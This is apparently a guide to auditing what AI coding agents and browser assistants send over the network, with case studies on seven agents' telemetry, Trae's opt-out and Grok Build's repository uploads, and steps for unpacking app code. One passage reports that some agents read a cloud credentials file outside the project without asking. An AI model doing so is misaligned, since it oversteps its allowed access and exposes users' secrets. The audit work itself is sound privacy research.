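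A tester who watches only the main program can miss traffic from its helper processes. Claude Code's background agents run under a supervisor process that all terminals share, and the supervisor takes its environment from whichever terminal starts it first. If the tester sets a proxy variable in a second terminal, it silently fails to reach those agents, which keep working while the log shows no model requests from them. Putting the variable in Claude Code's settings file or capturing traffic from the whole computer solves this. Counting bytes for only one process can also miss traffic, and an early draft of cereblab's audit wrongly ruled out a large upload for this reason.

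Uploads may also go straight to a storage provider such as Amazon or Google. The vendor's server gives the client a pre-signed address, a temporary web address with permission to upload built in, and the client sends the file there. A tester who filters the log by the vendor's domain will see a small reply containing a long address but miss the large upload that follows. The address alone doesn't prove that an upload took place. Speedscale recorded Cursor receiving one for a zip file in an Amazon storage area named "cursor-user-debugging-data", but saw no zip file leave the computer. The recording shows that Cursor had somewhere to upload the file, but not whether it ever does so or what the file would contain.

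Finally, the recording may end too early. During one 30-minute run, JetBrains' coding agent sent telemetry in only six requests, some larger than 20 KB, so a five-minute recording could easily have missed them all. If the last entry in the log is part of an upload, or files are still waiting in the application's upload folder, the recording is probably incomplete. The tester should keep recording until the traffic stops, then close and reopen the application in case it saves unsent data for the next start.

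### Why a missing marker is weaker evidence

A marker found in the traffic probably means that the client sent data from the file, but a missing marker is harder to interpret. The client may not have sent the file, may have sent it by one of the routes above, may have sent only part of it, or may send it only in some sessions.

A missing marker is stronger evidence that the client didn't send the file when the recording was more likely to catch it. Suppose the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the client sends the file. If the recording would reveal a sent marker 90% of the time, failing to find it lowers that chance to about 9%. If the recording would reveal it half the time, the chance falls only to about 33%.

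A good way to test the recording is to ask the agent to open the file and then check that the marker appears. This tests only the model requests, so it doesn't show that the proxy would have caught a helper process uploading an archive to a storage provider. To check for missed uploads like that, the tester can compare the total outgoing bytes in the packet capture with the total in the decrypted recording. A large gap means that the proxy missed some traffic.

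### An invented example

Quill is an imaginary coding agent. The tester gives it a project with three files, each containing its own marker:

- README.md, 2 KB of ordinary text
- .env, 60 bytes, with a fake password, which Git has instructions to ignore
- data.bin, 20 MB of random data with its marker at the start and end

The decrypted traffic goes to two addresses, one for model requests and one for compressed archives, which the tester saves and unpacks. The server replies to every archive with status code 200.

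| Run | Sent in model requests | Markers there | Sent in archives | Markers there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle for 30 minutes | 0 | None | 0 | None |
| Told to read nothing | 38 KB | None | 20.1 MB | README.md, data.bin |
| Correct the spelling in README.md | 126 KB | README.md | 20.1 MB | README.md, data.bin |

In the second run, the client uploaded README.md and data.bin although the model had asked for no files. The model requests totaled 38 KB, so they couldn't have contained the 20 MB of random data in data.bin. README.md was small enough to fit, but its marker doesn't appear in the requests and the model made no tool calls, which indicates that the file wasn't included. In the third run, README.md also appears in a model request, as the task requires.

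If the tester had been unable to unpack the archives, the evidence would be weaker, because an upload of 20.1 MB from a project of about 20 MB suggests a copy of the project but doesn't prove it. The tester could then double the size of data.bin and repeat the run. If the upload grew to about 40 MB, it would be hard to explain as anything but a copy of the project.

The marker from .env does not appear in the recording. The tester then asks Quill to open the file, and the marker appears in a model request, which shows that the recording can catch it there. In the second run, the packet capture counted 20.7 MB of outgoing traffic, about 3% more than the decrypted total, which is roughly what packet headers add. That rules out a second, hidden upload of data.bin but not an upload of .env, because 60 bytes would be too small to notice in the difference.

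The tester can report that this version of Quill, on the recorded date, uploaded the contents of README.md and data.bin in a session where the model opened no files, and that the server accepted them. For .env, the tester can report only that, in three runs, one of each kind, its marker did not appear in the decrypted traffic until the agent opened the file on request.

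## Comparing tools under the same test, and checking whether opt-outs work

A recording of one tool doesn't show whether its behaviour is unusual. If a coding agent sends 200 KB with every prompt, the tester needs to see other agents do the same task before calling that excessive. To test an opt-out, the tester needs to compare recordings of the same tool with the setting on and off. Pye made both kinds of comparison in a study of seven coding agents for the network security firm Chaser Systems between July and September 2025.

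### Seven coding agents on one scripted task

Each agent started with a small Flappy Bird game written in Python. Pye asked it to explore the project, add a leaderboard that stored scores in a local database, commit and push the changes, run the tests, and upload the test report to a public file-sharing site. In the editors and plugins, Pye also typed the start of two functions and let the tool complete them. The last two prompts concerned the user's Amazon cloud account, and one asked for the contents of a credentials file outside the project folder.

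Where the agent allowed it, Pye ran this script with telemetry off, with telemetry on, and with telemetry on while the proxy blocked the telemetry addresses. In the blocked runs, the proxy still counted what the client tried to send. The sizes include the servers' replies, so they are larger than the amount that left the computer.

| Agent and version | Telemetry on | Telemetry off | On, but blocked |
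|---|---|---|---|
| Junie 252.284.66 (JetBrains) | 6 requests in 30 minutes | None noted | Worked normally |
| Gemini CLI 0.1.21 | 8 requests | None noted | Over 100 more requests, about 150 times as much attempted data |
| Codex CLI 0.9.0 | No separate telemetry seen | No switch found | Not run |
| Claude Code 1.0.85 | Nearly 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB | None noted | Worked normally, with many more empty requests to the main address |
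| Zed 0.201.6 | About 5 requests | None noted if turned off before the first launch | Worked normally |
| Copilot 1.364.0 in VS Code 1.103.1 | About 260 requests to four addresses | Some requests continued | Worked normally, with far fewer requests |
| Cursor 1.5.9 | Requests to many paths on four hosts | No switch found | No result given |

Much of the difference between Claude Code's total and Junie's six requests comes from batching. Claude Code sent most events separately, at an average of about 2.4 KB each including the reply, while Junie saved its events and sent them in long lists. Many of Claude Code's events were almost entirely identifiers and other metadata. The contents of the requests matter more than their number. Some of Cursor's telemetry, for example, included the full paths of files in the project, which Pye could read even though much of the surrounding data was encoded.

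Copilot's opt-out apparently stopped most of the telemetry, but not all of it. With telemetry off, the client still sent six requests to two telemetry addresses. The request bodies were empty, but the headers contained a client identifier and version numbers. The setting didn't seem to affect requests to a third address, though with telemetry on there were only four of these, containing little more than basic system information. The busiest address received 180 requests with telemetry on, and Pye mentions none to it with telemetry off.

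Pye found no telemetry switch in Cursor, and compared Privacy Mode with the default Share Data mode instead. The telemetry looked the same in both modes, and Cursor uploaded project files either way. Privacy Mode may still have an effect, because it mainly governs storage and training, and a traffic recording can't test a setting that takes effect only on the server. Cursor's client sends the mode in a header on its requests, and the server presumably uses it to determine what to keep. Codex had a similar option for training in OpenAI's web console, and turning it on made no difference to the traffic either.

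Blocking the telemetry addresses didn't stop any of the agents from working, but it changed their traffic. Gemini CLI apparently kept retrying, until its attempted telemetry was almost twice the size of its model requests. Copilot sent fewer requests. In Claude Code, empty requests to api.anthropic.com rose from about 24% of all requests to 90%. With telemetry on, Junie first downloaded 1.9 MB of extra configuration data about which events to record. When Pye blocked that download, Junie never created the telemetry requests. Blocking telemetry therefore shows whether an application can work without it, but doesn't reliably show how much the application normally sends.

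Besides telemetry, code completion also sent data without the user submitting a prompt. Every few characters the user typed, Zed sent its server the open file and recent changes to other files. Copilot sent the class the user was editing and one other file. Pye saw no such traffic from Junie and thought Junie might produce its completions locally.

The request for the Amazon credentials file tested how easily an agent could read outside the project. Codex, which Pye ran in its "full-auto" mode, and Zed read the file without asking, although Zed warned that the credentials were now in the chat. Junie, Cursor and Claude Code asked for confirmation first, though Claude Code sometimes only gave Pye a command to run. Gemini CLI and Copilot refused. These results show that some agents would let a credentials file reach the model without further approval from the user. They are not evidence of secret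 collection, because the prompt asked for the file.

The study is better evidence about what each tool sent than about which tool sends least. Pye used Claude Sonnet 4 where possible, but Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot ran other models, and Cursor chose its own. A model that takes fewer steps produces less traffic, so the model as well as the client could explain why Codex transferred less than a third as much data as Junie or Gemini CLI. Chaser Systems sells DiscrimiNAT, which filters outgoing network traffic, and the study recommends such filtering. The study includes the prompts, the versions and samples of the recorded requests, so a sceptical reader can repeat the test.

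Several of the results are now out of date:

- Claude Code has changed where it sends telemetry, as the later recordings and documentation described above show.
- Codex now sends usage metrics. A test in October 2026 recorded about 400 KB of them going to ab.chatgpt.com.
- JetBrains' data notice, as it stood in February 2026, lets the company collect operational and product metadata by default from products under its AI terms. In Pye's test, PyCharm, the editor that Junie ran in, made the user choose whether to turn telemetry on.
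- Google has moved personal accounts from Gemini CLI to Antigravity.
- SpaceX has renamed Cursor "Grok Build" and rebuilt its agent, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

The last change is also likely to cause confusion, because an earlier, separate product called Grok Build uploaded users' repositories in July 2026. A finding about "Grok Build" now needs a version number and a date to show which program it describes.

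### Trae's telemetry switch

Trae is a code editor that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, built from the open-source parts of VS Code and offered free with access to Claude and GPT models. The security firm Unit 221B examined version 1.0.10282 on a Mac in spring 2025. Its article *Unveiling Trae* reports that the editor contacted at least five ByteDance domains and sent telemetry about every 30 seconds while idle. However, its timeline shows five telemetry requests in four minutes, which is closer to one a minute.

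Unit 221B also found the full text of open files in traffic on 127.0.0.1, an address that refers to the user's own computer, so one part of Trae was passing the files to another. The firm could not confirm that any of the text then went to ByteDance, because the outgoing telemetry was compressed or encrypted. In its key findings, the firm nevertheless describes portions as "potentially transmitted to remote servers", which a hurried reader could mistake for an observed upload.

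In July 2025 a programmer writing as segfault22 tested the telemetry opt-out in Trae, ByteDance's code editor. *Performance and telemetry analysis of Trae IDE, ByteDance's VSCode fork* reports that turning telemetry off did not stop the traffic and made some of it more frequent. According to Neowin's *ByteDance's VS Code fork Trae is a resource hog*, the full analysis found about 500 calls and 26 MB of data in seven minutes with telemetry off. The data included hardware details, lasting identifiers for the user and machine, time spent in the editor and obscured file paths. The calls averaged about 52 KB, some twenty times the average for Claude Code's telemetry in Pye's test. Neowin doesn't break down the 26 MB, so the total can't show whether source code was included.

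A commenter on the post, kiitos, noticed a possible flaw. In the screen recording, Trae displayed a warning that the new setting required a restart, and the tester dismissed it. In reply, segfault22 said the telemetry was the same with and without a restart.

On 30 July, ByteDance changed the text beside the switch to say that it covered only telemetry collected through the VS Code framework, and that telemetry from "other Trae tools" would continue. Windows Central asked which tools those were, but had not received an answer when it published *ByteDance clarifies concerns over Trae, its fork of Microsoft’s Visual Studio Code*. So segfault22 was right that Trae kept sending data after the user turned telemetry off. But calling the switch "purely cosmetic" went too far if, as ByteDance said, it did control the VS Code telemetry. A fairer test would have compared the traffic to each address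 separately, since Unit 221B had seen Trae contact Microsoft's telemetry service as well as ByteDance's.

segfault22 had also accused ByteDance of censorship, after Trae's Discord server muted the account for seven days. The cause turned out to be a filter on the word "tokens", apparently meant for cryptocurrency spam. This had no bearing on the network findings, but it had made the original report sound more sinister.

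### Setting up an opt-out test

The tester would have avoided the dispute over the restart by closing every editor process after each change. If the tester records one session with telemetry on and then one with it off, the second may send less data only because the application has finished its first-day setup. Recording a third session with telemetry back on makes it easier to spot when a drop has been wrongly credited to the opt-out. Each session should use the same prompts and last the same time.

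The tester also has to choose when to apply the setting. Pye turned Zed's telemetry off in a configuration file before the first launch. In a short additional run, Pye turned it off on the welcome screen, but Zed had already sent one request containing several identifiers and a record that the application had been opened for the first time. The setting worked, but most people would reach it too late to stop that first request.

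Tools send some data only after a particular event. According to Zed's documentation, the editor sends crash reports at the next launch after a crash, so a test without a crash can't show whether the crash-report setting works.

Settings can also override one another. In a comment on cereblab's audit of Grok Build, a user called wetlink wrote that the program ignored two privacy settings in its configuration file. The user later withdrew the claim. The terminal used for the test already had environment variables for the same settings, and Grok Build gives those priority over the file. In a terminal without those variables, the file's settings worked. A tester who finds that a switch does nothing should check whether the same setting is controlled elsewhere, such as by an environment variable or an employer's policy.

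### Browser assistants and chatbots

A browser assistant is a chatbot that runs as a browser extension and can read the pages the user visits, including private ones. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded the traffic of ten popular browser assistants while using them to search, browse and summarise pages. Nine generated their answers on a server, and some did so automatically when the user typed a search.

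The assistants sent their vendors anything from part of a page to its full HTML, which contains all its text. One of them, Merlin, also sent what the user had typed into forms. During the tests, it collected medical records from a university health portal and a Social Security number entered on the US tax agency's website. The researchers had opened the assistant on those pages, so this isn't evidence that Merlin watches every page in the background. But a user who asks for a summary of a page probably doesn't expect the assistant to send the vendor the contents of a half-completed form too.

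Merlin and another assistant, Sider, sent user and chat identifiers to Google Analytics, and TinaMind sent them to another Google analytics address. Merlin also sent Google the text of the user's question. Sending that text is more serious than sending the counts and timings in most of the coding agents' telemetry, because a question to a browser assistant can reveal a great deal.

Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants built a profile of the user. The researchers revealed a location, age, gender, level of wealth and set of interests through their searches and reading, then asked questions whose answers would differ if the assistant had remembered these details. In the search tests, four assistants used all five attributes. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of doing so.

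Unlike a traffic recording, this method gives some evidence about what happens to data after it reaches the company's servers. It doesn't show where the profile is kept, though. Two of the ten assistants stored the full chat history in the browser, and four sent earlier conversations to their servers again, so an assistant could seem to remember someone only because the extension had just sent the old messages again. To check for this, a tester could delete the extension's local data, sign in again and repeat the questions.

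The approach also suits desktop chatbots. The tester can put one marker in a document open in another window and a second on the clipboard, then send the chatbot a short message with nothing attached. If either marker appears in the traffic, the application has sent something the user didn't give it. For a browser assistant, the tester can type a marker into a web form without submitting it.

### Looking for Grok Build's upload in other tools

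After finding that Grok Build uploaded whole repositories, cereblab tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini the same way. Neither Claude Code nor Codex sent a repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but a usage quota cut short its run on a realistic task, according to The Hacker News. The Grok Build result had already shown that the method could detect a bundle, which a test that found nothing in a single tool would not have shown.

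Gemini's unfinished run should count as missing data. A quota also interrupted one of cereblab's runs with Grok Build, after the client had prepared a list of files for upload but before it sent their contents. Someone who had only that recording might have wrongly concluded that Grok Build doesn't upload the contents of files.

The other tools did not keep secrets out of their model requests either. In a copy of the comparison table published by Live in the Future, the entry for Claude Code and Codex under unredacted secrets is "Only files it opened". Unlike them, Grok Build also uploaded files that the model never opened.

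In October, a second comparison, The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), reported three runs each of Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex CLI 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1. The test put markers in four places, searched every request for them and for the signature of a Git bundle, and found neither in any of the nine runs. The only large message outside the model requests was Codex's 400 KB of metrics, which contained measurement names but no file contents.

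The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the judge for an article that tests an Anthropic product. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though the article does limit its finding to one prompt, one machine and default settings.

That scope leaves a gap in the evidence on Gemini CLI. cereblab's realistic task did not finish, and The Stochastic Parrot's comparison did not include a realistic task. Pye's runs included a long, realistic task, and nearly all of Gemini CLI's requests went to the address that handled its model requests. But Pye used a version more than a year older and was not looking for bundles. Together, the three tests make a routine upload like Grok Build's unlikely, but they don't rule out an upload that a current version makes only after it has edited code.

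### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that a tool uploads the user's project at random in a fraction *p* of sessions, and that the recording would always reveal it. The chance of seeing no upload in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest upload rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

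If the tool uploaded the project in about 28% of sessions, a tester would still see no uploads in nine runs about one time in twenty. Higher rates would make that result even rarer, so the tester can reject them, but lower rates remain possible.

| Clean runs | Highest upload rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about twenty runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

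The Stochastic Parrot's nine runs covered three programs from three companies, with three runs each. A clean run of Codex is hardly evidence about Claude Code, so the 28% shouldn't be applied here, and the figure for each tool is 63%. Three runs alone can't rule out that Claude Code uploads repositories in as many as 63% of sessions. That doesn't make such a rate likely, but confidence in the tool has to come partly from other evidence, such as its code.

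An imperfect recording weakens the result further. If the recording reveals only half of all uploads, nine clean runs are compatible with an upload rate of up to about 57%. cereblab had a false negative of this kind in a control run. The marker from a file that Grok Build had been told not to open appeared in none of the captured requests, but cereblab had been unable to unpack the archive that might have contained the file.

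The formula also requires independent runs, and runs that repeat a prompt in the same project may not be independent. Pye's recordings showed that Cursor uploaded complete files the first time and later sent only the changes. A tester who began recording on the second day would see small updates and could run the test fifty times without catching the original upload. Each run therefore needs a fresh installation and a new project with new random contents.

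Even 300 clean runs can miss an upload that depends on a condition. If a vendor turns uploads on for 5% of accounts, a tester with one account has a 95% chance of being outside that group, and in that case every run will be clean, however many there are. Running the test once on each of 59 randomly chosen accounts would leave only about a 5% chance of missing the group. But a tester can't draw accounts at random from a vendor's customers. If someone opens 59 new accounts from the same city in the same week, the accounts will be very similar, and the vendor may treat them all alike.

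Vendors can make such distinctions. Trae's client gets its feature settings from a ByteDance server, and Unit 221B noted that these could vary by region, user or workspace. A tool's behavior can also change from one day to the next. On 13 July 2026, cereblab ran the same version of Grok Build six more times and recorded no repository uploads, because the server's settings had changed. By the formula, six clean runs rule out any upload rate above 39%. That limit was valid for cereblab's account that day, but it would have been badly wrong for the same program a few days earlier.

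A tester with time for 30 runs usually learns more by varying them than by repeating one. The runs can include paid and free accounts and large and small projects, and a few can take place weeks later or from another country. Rerunning the set after each update is also worthwhile. If all 30 runs are clean, the tester should list the conditions, because a reader whose account or country isn't on the list can't assume that the result applies to them.

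## A full traffic audit: Grok Build in July 2026

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, cereblab published recordings showing that Grok Build, which runs in the terminal, uploaded whole repositories to SpaceXAI. The audit is worth following from start to finish because the write-up includes the mistakes and gaps as well as the results.

### The setup

cereblab ran version 0.2.93 on a Mac, signed in with a consumer account, and published the hash of the program file. The recording needed only mitmproxy and two environment variables. One directed Grok Build's traffic to the proxy, and the other told it to trust the proxy's certificate. Grok Build doesn't use certificate pinning, so it accepted the certificate. For each request, a script logged the address, the size and the server's status code, and it saved the contents of requests to the company's own servers.

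This set-up can miss traffic. That would have been a serious weakness if the recording had shown no uploads, but it matters much less for the uploads the proxy recorded.

cereblab also copied files from the folder ~/.grok/upload_queue, where Grok Build keeps data waiting for upload. The copying had to happen during a run, before the client cleared the folder. On large projects the folder could grow to tens of gigabytes and fill the disk, so some users may have noticed the problem without recording any traffic.

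The first test repository was a throwaway project with six planted markers. Two of them, a fake API key and a fake database password, were in a secrets file, and both began with CANARY7F3A9.

### Model requests and storage uploads

Grok Build sent project data in two kinds of request. Model requests went to the path /v1/responses and uploads went to /v1/storage. Both mostly used the same host, cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, so a tester who looked only at hostnames couldn't have told them apart.

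When the model read the secrets file, the client sent the file's text in a model request, as other coding agents do. One captured request of 48,070 bytes contained both fake credentials in full. cereblab accepted that a cloud agent must send the files it reads, but objected that the client had removed nothing from a file that obviously held secrets.

The storage uploads included a copy of the project and an archive of the session, which contained the text of files the model had read. cereblab also found the fake credentials in a session archive, so these uploads were a second way for the credentials to leave the computer. The evidence for this is less direct, because the archive came from the upload folder on disk and the saved log of successful storage uploads came from a different run.

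Grok Build also sent telemetry to grok.com and to Mixpanel, an analytics company.

### The 12 GB repository

To find out how much of a project the client would upload, cereblab made repositories of random files in increasing sizes, from 64 MB to about 12 GB. The model read none of the files in the largest.

| | Model requests | Storage requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total sent | 196,705 bytes (192 KB) | 5,476,228,005 bytes (5.10 GiB) |
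| Typical or largest size | Largest 60,394 bytes | 73 chunks of about 75 MB |
| Refused by the server | 4, over a usage quota | None of 83 |

The storage uploads were about 27,800 times as large as the model requests. Gigabytes of random data cannot fit into 192 KB, so the model could not have read the files the client was uploading. cereblab did not save the exact prompt for this session, but this conclusion does not depend on it.

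The server's replies also show that the client kept uploading the project after the model stopped answering. When the free account ran out of quota during the session, the server began refusing model requests but accepted another 76 storage requests.

The evidence from the smaller repositories is weaker because cereblab watched those uploads live but didn't keep the logs. For a repository of about 600 MB, the client sent 7.5 MB chunks, and for one of about 3 GB, it sent 50 MB parts directly to Google's storage service. The 64 MB repository produced an upload of only 48 MB, although random data shouldn't compress. The files may have been random data written as base64 text, which does compress by about a quarter.

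### Recovering a file that the agent had not opened

The 12 GB recording shows that a great deal of data left the computer, but the sizes don't identify the files. Some of the 5.10 GiB could even be the same files twice. The commenter wetlink, who also tested the privacy settings, described logs in which Grok Build prepared one copy of the project before each turn and another after it. (A turn is one prompt and the work that follows.)

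For a more direct test, cereblab used a real project, cereblab_api. A usage quota had interrupted an earlier attempt, so this time cereblab used an account with a SuperGrok subscription, which had higher limits. The project contained a new file, src/_probe/never_read_canary.txt, with its own marker. The prompt was "Reply with exactly: OK. Do not read or open any files."

Grok Build sent a 152,102-byte request to /v1/storage, and the server replied with status code 200. The request contained a Git bundle. cereblab ran "git clone" on it, the command programmers use to copy a repository, and got a working project of 47 files with its history of four commits. The planted file was there with its marker intact.

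This proves more than the 12 GB recording because the opened bundle contains the file's text, so there is no need to infer what the client sent from the size of the upload. A tester who only counted bytes would have ignored this 152 KB request, since that size is normal for a coding agent.

The client must have packed up the repository, because the traffic contained a bundle with 47 files and four commits. If the model had disobeyed the prompt and opened the planted file, the marker would have appeared in the traffic, but reading one file wouldn't have produced that bundle.

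cereblab repeated the test on an unrelated project, cereblab_auth. Grok Build uploaded a bundle of 31,743 bytes, and cloning it recovered a different marker from another unread file. Two results from one person's computer are not a large sample, but they make it unlikely that something peculiar to the first project caused the upload.

The 12 GB run is still useful because two small projects can't show what the client does with a large one. For example, the client might have skipped anything over 100 MB.

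### What the names in the program added

The recording shows most uploads going to cli-chat-proxy.grok.com, but not what that server did with them. To find out, cereblab searched the compiled program for readable text and found "grok-code-session-traces", "storage.googleapis.com" and the message "Uploading bytes to GCS via proxy". GCS is Google Cloud Storage, and grok-code-session-traces is the name of a storage area, or bucket, in it.

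A file from the upload folder supported this reading. It listed project files, including the planted one, and gave each a destination in the same bucket. cereblab had also seen the client contact the bucket directly during the 3 GB test, but that log was accidentally overwritten.

Other names described the upload, such as "after_codebase.tar.gz" and "collecting workspace files", and part of the source code came from a component named xai-data-collector. These names show that programmers wrote code specifically to collect the project and upload it, but not why they did so. One commenter on the audit hoped that the whole thing was a mistake, but it is unlikely to have been a bug that happened to send too much.

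Names like these can also mislead. The program contains a library for Amazon's storage service, so a tester who searched the file without recording traffic might have reported uploads to Amazon.

cereblab described transmission, acceptance and storage as proved. The recordings prove the first two. For storage, they offer a success reply and a planned destination, which is good evidence but leaves a small gap. The company itself closed it. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a statement in which it promised to delete all coding data that it had "previously retained".

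### "Improve the model" and the company's statement

The run that recovered the planted file from cereblab_api also tested a privacy setting. cereblab had turned off "Improve the model" in the account's data settings, but Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway. The server was still sending the client the setting trace_upload_enabled with the value "true".

The company's statement seems to contradict this: "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected." Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that "your privacy settings are always respected", according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

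However, "Improve the model" is a training setting, and the company's consumer policy presented it as one, according to cereblab. The company's sentence is about "data upload", and the quoted statement doesn't name the setting it means. There were several candidates:

| Control | What it covers | What testers found |
|---|---|---|
| "Improve the model", in the online account | Training | The repository upload continued with it off |
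| disable_codebase_upload, in the configuration file | Copies of the project | With it on, the client queued no copies |
| trace_upload and telemetry, in the configuration file | Session archives | With both off, the client disabled these uploads |
| /privacy, a command in Grok Build | Retention | It didn't block what the client sent |

The results for the two configuration-file rows come from wetlink, and the others come from cereblab. In wetlink's test, disable_codebase_upload worked even when an environment variable was forcing uploads on. The test relied on Grok Build's own log, which is weaker evidence than decrypted traffic. The result still supports the company's claim if the company meant that setting.

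Another SpaceXAI statement makes this interpretation less certain. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) quotes the company directing users to the /privacy command, which it said would turn off retention and delete data the client had already synced. cereblab objected that this command wasn't what had stopped the uploads, and says the company added the command only after the audit came out. If the company meant retention when it wrote "data upload", its sentence was badly worded, and a user could have read it as a promise about transmission.

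So the audit doesn't show that the company's statement was false. But even if the statement is true, someone who had turned off "Improve the model" could still have had their repositories uploaded. Training and uploads had separate controls, and The Hacker News says that users could see only one of them. That goes slightly too far, because wetlink found the trace_upload and telemetry settings in a configuration guide included with the program. But a user would have had to suspect an upload before looking for a way to turn it off.

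The missing test is a pair of recordings made while the server still allowed uploads, one with disable_codebase_upload on and one with it off.

### What the audit did not prove

cereblab explicitly did not claim that the company trained on the uploaded code. The recordings contain no evidence about that either way.

The audit also didn't establish what happens to files that Git is set to ignore. Programmers often have Git ignore .env so that they don't commit their passwords, but in cereblab's runs Git was tracking the secrets file. The Hacker News states that an ignored file stayed out of the bundle if nobody had ever committed it. That follows because a Git bundle contains only what is in the repository's history.

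But Grok Build may have had other ways to upload such a file. The names in the program and wetlink's logs both refer to compressed archives of the project, which could hold files that Git doesn't track. cereblab counted 298 files in cereblab_api during one run and 47 in the bundle from another, without explaining the difference. Willison quotes a user who ran Grok Build in their home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys (which give access to other computers), a password manager's database, photos and videos. Few people track all of that in Git, so if the report is accurate, the client probably uploaded untracked files, at least in folders that weren't repositories. Putting a marker in an ignored file would have been an easy way to check.

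The 12 GB upload may not have finished. cereblab stopped recording when a little under half of the repository's size had been sent and the client was still sending 75 MB chunks. The server's settings also limited each file to 1 GiB, so a project with very large files might not have uploaded completely. Neither point matters much for a project with 50 MB of source code.

cereblab found no mention of the uploads in the install script or the quickstart guide, but had not searched all of the company's documentation. That limit mattered, because the bundled configuration guide contained two of the relevant settings. wetlink doesn't say whether the guide also explained that Grok Build copied whole repositories. It is therefore about right to say that the setup materials don't mention the uploads, but too strong to say that the company never documented them.

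### The retracted conclusion

At first, cereblab concluded that the client prepared several gigabytes of data, failed to upload them and deleted them from the disk. cereblab based this on nettop, a Mac tool that shows how much network traffic each process generates. The process that cereblab was watching had sent less than 1 MB.

The measurement was correct for that process, but a separate process coordinated the uploads. Some data could also go straight to Google through pre-signed addresses, so a count limited to the company's servers would have missed it. The proxy later recorded the uploads, and cereblab withdrew the conclusion.

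The upload folder couldn't show whether data had been sent, because the client emptied it after both successful and failed uploads. cereblab also mentions a draft that made the opposite mistake of treating the emptying folder as proof that the data had been sent. The final audit relies instead on the contents and sizes of recorded requests.

### Replications and disputes

Other people had very little time to repeat the recording. By 13 July, SpaceXAI had switched the uploads off from its servers.

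The most detailed independent evidence comes from wetlink, who had the same version of Grok Build on a different Mac, with a matching file hash. Its log there contained 339 entries for project copies queued for upload, from four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory. The log shows that Grok Build had prepared the same kind of upload on someone else's computer, but it doesn't confirm that the copies were sent.

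The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* also describes two users who checked their logs and believed that Grok Build had sent their private repositories. Another commenter on the audit, Dhravya, used Claude Code to examine the program and concluded that it uploaded the whole codebase by default. None of these people describes capturing a bundle and cloning it, so the strongest evidence still comes from cereblab alone.

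In its public statements, SpaceXAI discussed which users had been affected and what choices they had, but it did not deny the uploads. That is a fairly strong reason to accept the central finding, because the company could check its own servers and had a strong incentive to point out any error.

Some of the press coverage claimed more than the audit had shown. The Pragmatic Engineer wrote that Grok Build had uploaded every file it could find in the user's folder and had sent secrets "unencrypted". cereblab had shown that the client uploaded tracked files and didn't remove secrets from the text it sent, but the connection was encrypted. CBINEWS reported that the uploaded history included keys deleted months earlier, but cereblab's write-up doesn't report finding any.

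The purpose of the uploads is also in dispute. Musk said keeping some data was helpful for debugging. The Pragmatic Engineer replied that neither Git history nor .env files would be useful for that. The reply is too sweeping, because copies of the project from before and after a turn could help an engineer work out why the agent made a bad edit. The same copies could also help train a model to make better edits, and the recordings would look identical in either case.

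## Inspecting the application's code

A traffic recording shows only what the application did during the recorded sessions. Static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it, can reveal uploads that those sessions didn't trigger and the settings that control them. cereblab did a simple version of this by searching Grok Build for readable names. The tester should analyze a copy of the program with the same hash as the one used in the traffic test.

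### Getting to readable code

The method depends on how the vendor packaged the program.

| Program | Where the code is | First tools | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron desktop application | The archive app.asar | asar, then Prettier | Minified JavaScript |
| Package from npm | Its .js files | "npm pack", then Prettier | Minified JavaScript |
| JavaScript packed into an executable | One section of the file | strings, or a special unpacker | Minified JavaScript, often in pieces |
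| Program written in a language such as C++ or Rust | Processor instructions | strings, then a disassembler | Readable text and approximate code |

Electron is a framework for building desktop applications out of web pages, and Claude Desktop uses it. The blog noh.am gives commands for most of the following steps:

1. Find app.asar. On a Mac it is inside the application, in Contents/Resources. On Windows it is usually in a "resources" folder under AppData\Local.
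2. Copy it to an empty folder and run "npx asar extract app.asar extracted".
3. Open package.json, which names the file that starts the application, often main.js.
4. Run "npx prettier --write extracted/main.js" to restore the line breaks and indentation.
5. Search the whole folder for server addresses and for words such as "upload" and "telemetry".

The tester doesn't have to install the application first. fasterthanli.me's *Cracking Electron apps open* used the free program 7-Zip to extract app.asar from the Windows, Mac and Linux installers for the same drawing application. This didn't work on Figma's Mac download, a 2 MB program that only downloaded the full application. An Electron application can also include compiled modules (.node files), which the tester has to inspect with the tools used for compiled programs.

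A compiled program may be mostly JavaScript. *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026) examines the Mac version of Claude Code 2.1.214, a single 236 MB file. The commands "file" and "otool" showed that 181 MB of it was a section belonging to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and can pack an application into one executable. The command "strings -a -n 200", which prints every piece of text at least 200 characters long, then recovered 24 MB of text, including much of the application's code. The 200-character minimum keeps out noise but also drops shorter text stored by itself, such as a server address. A second search with a minimum of eight characters would catch those.

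A disassembler translates processor instructions into a form that people can read, and many can also reconstruct approximate source code. Bustamante ran Ghidra, a free disassembler from the US National Security Agency, on the whole file. After 47 minutes it had found 72,108 functions, but almost all of that code was Bun itself. When a program contains no JavaScript, the tester relies mainly on the disassembler. The tester finds a server address in the program's text, uses Ghidra to find the functions that refer to it, and reads those functions and the ones that call them.

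### What survives minification

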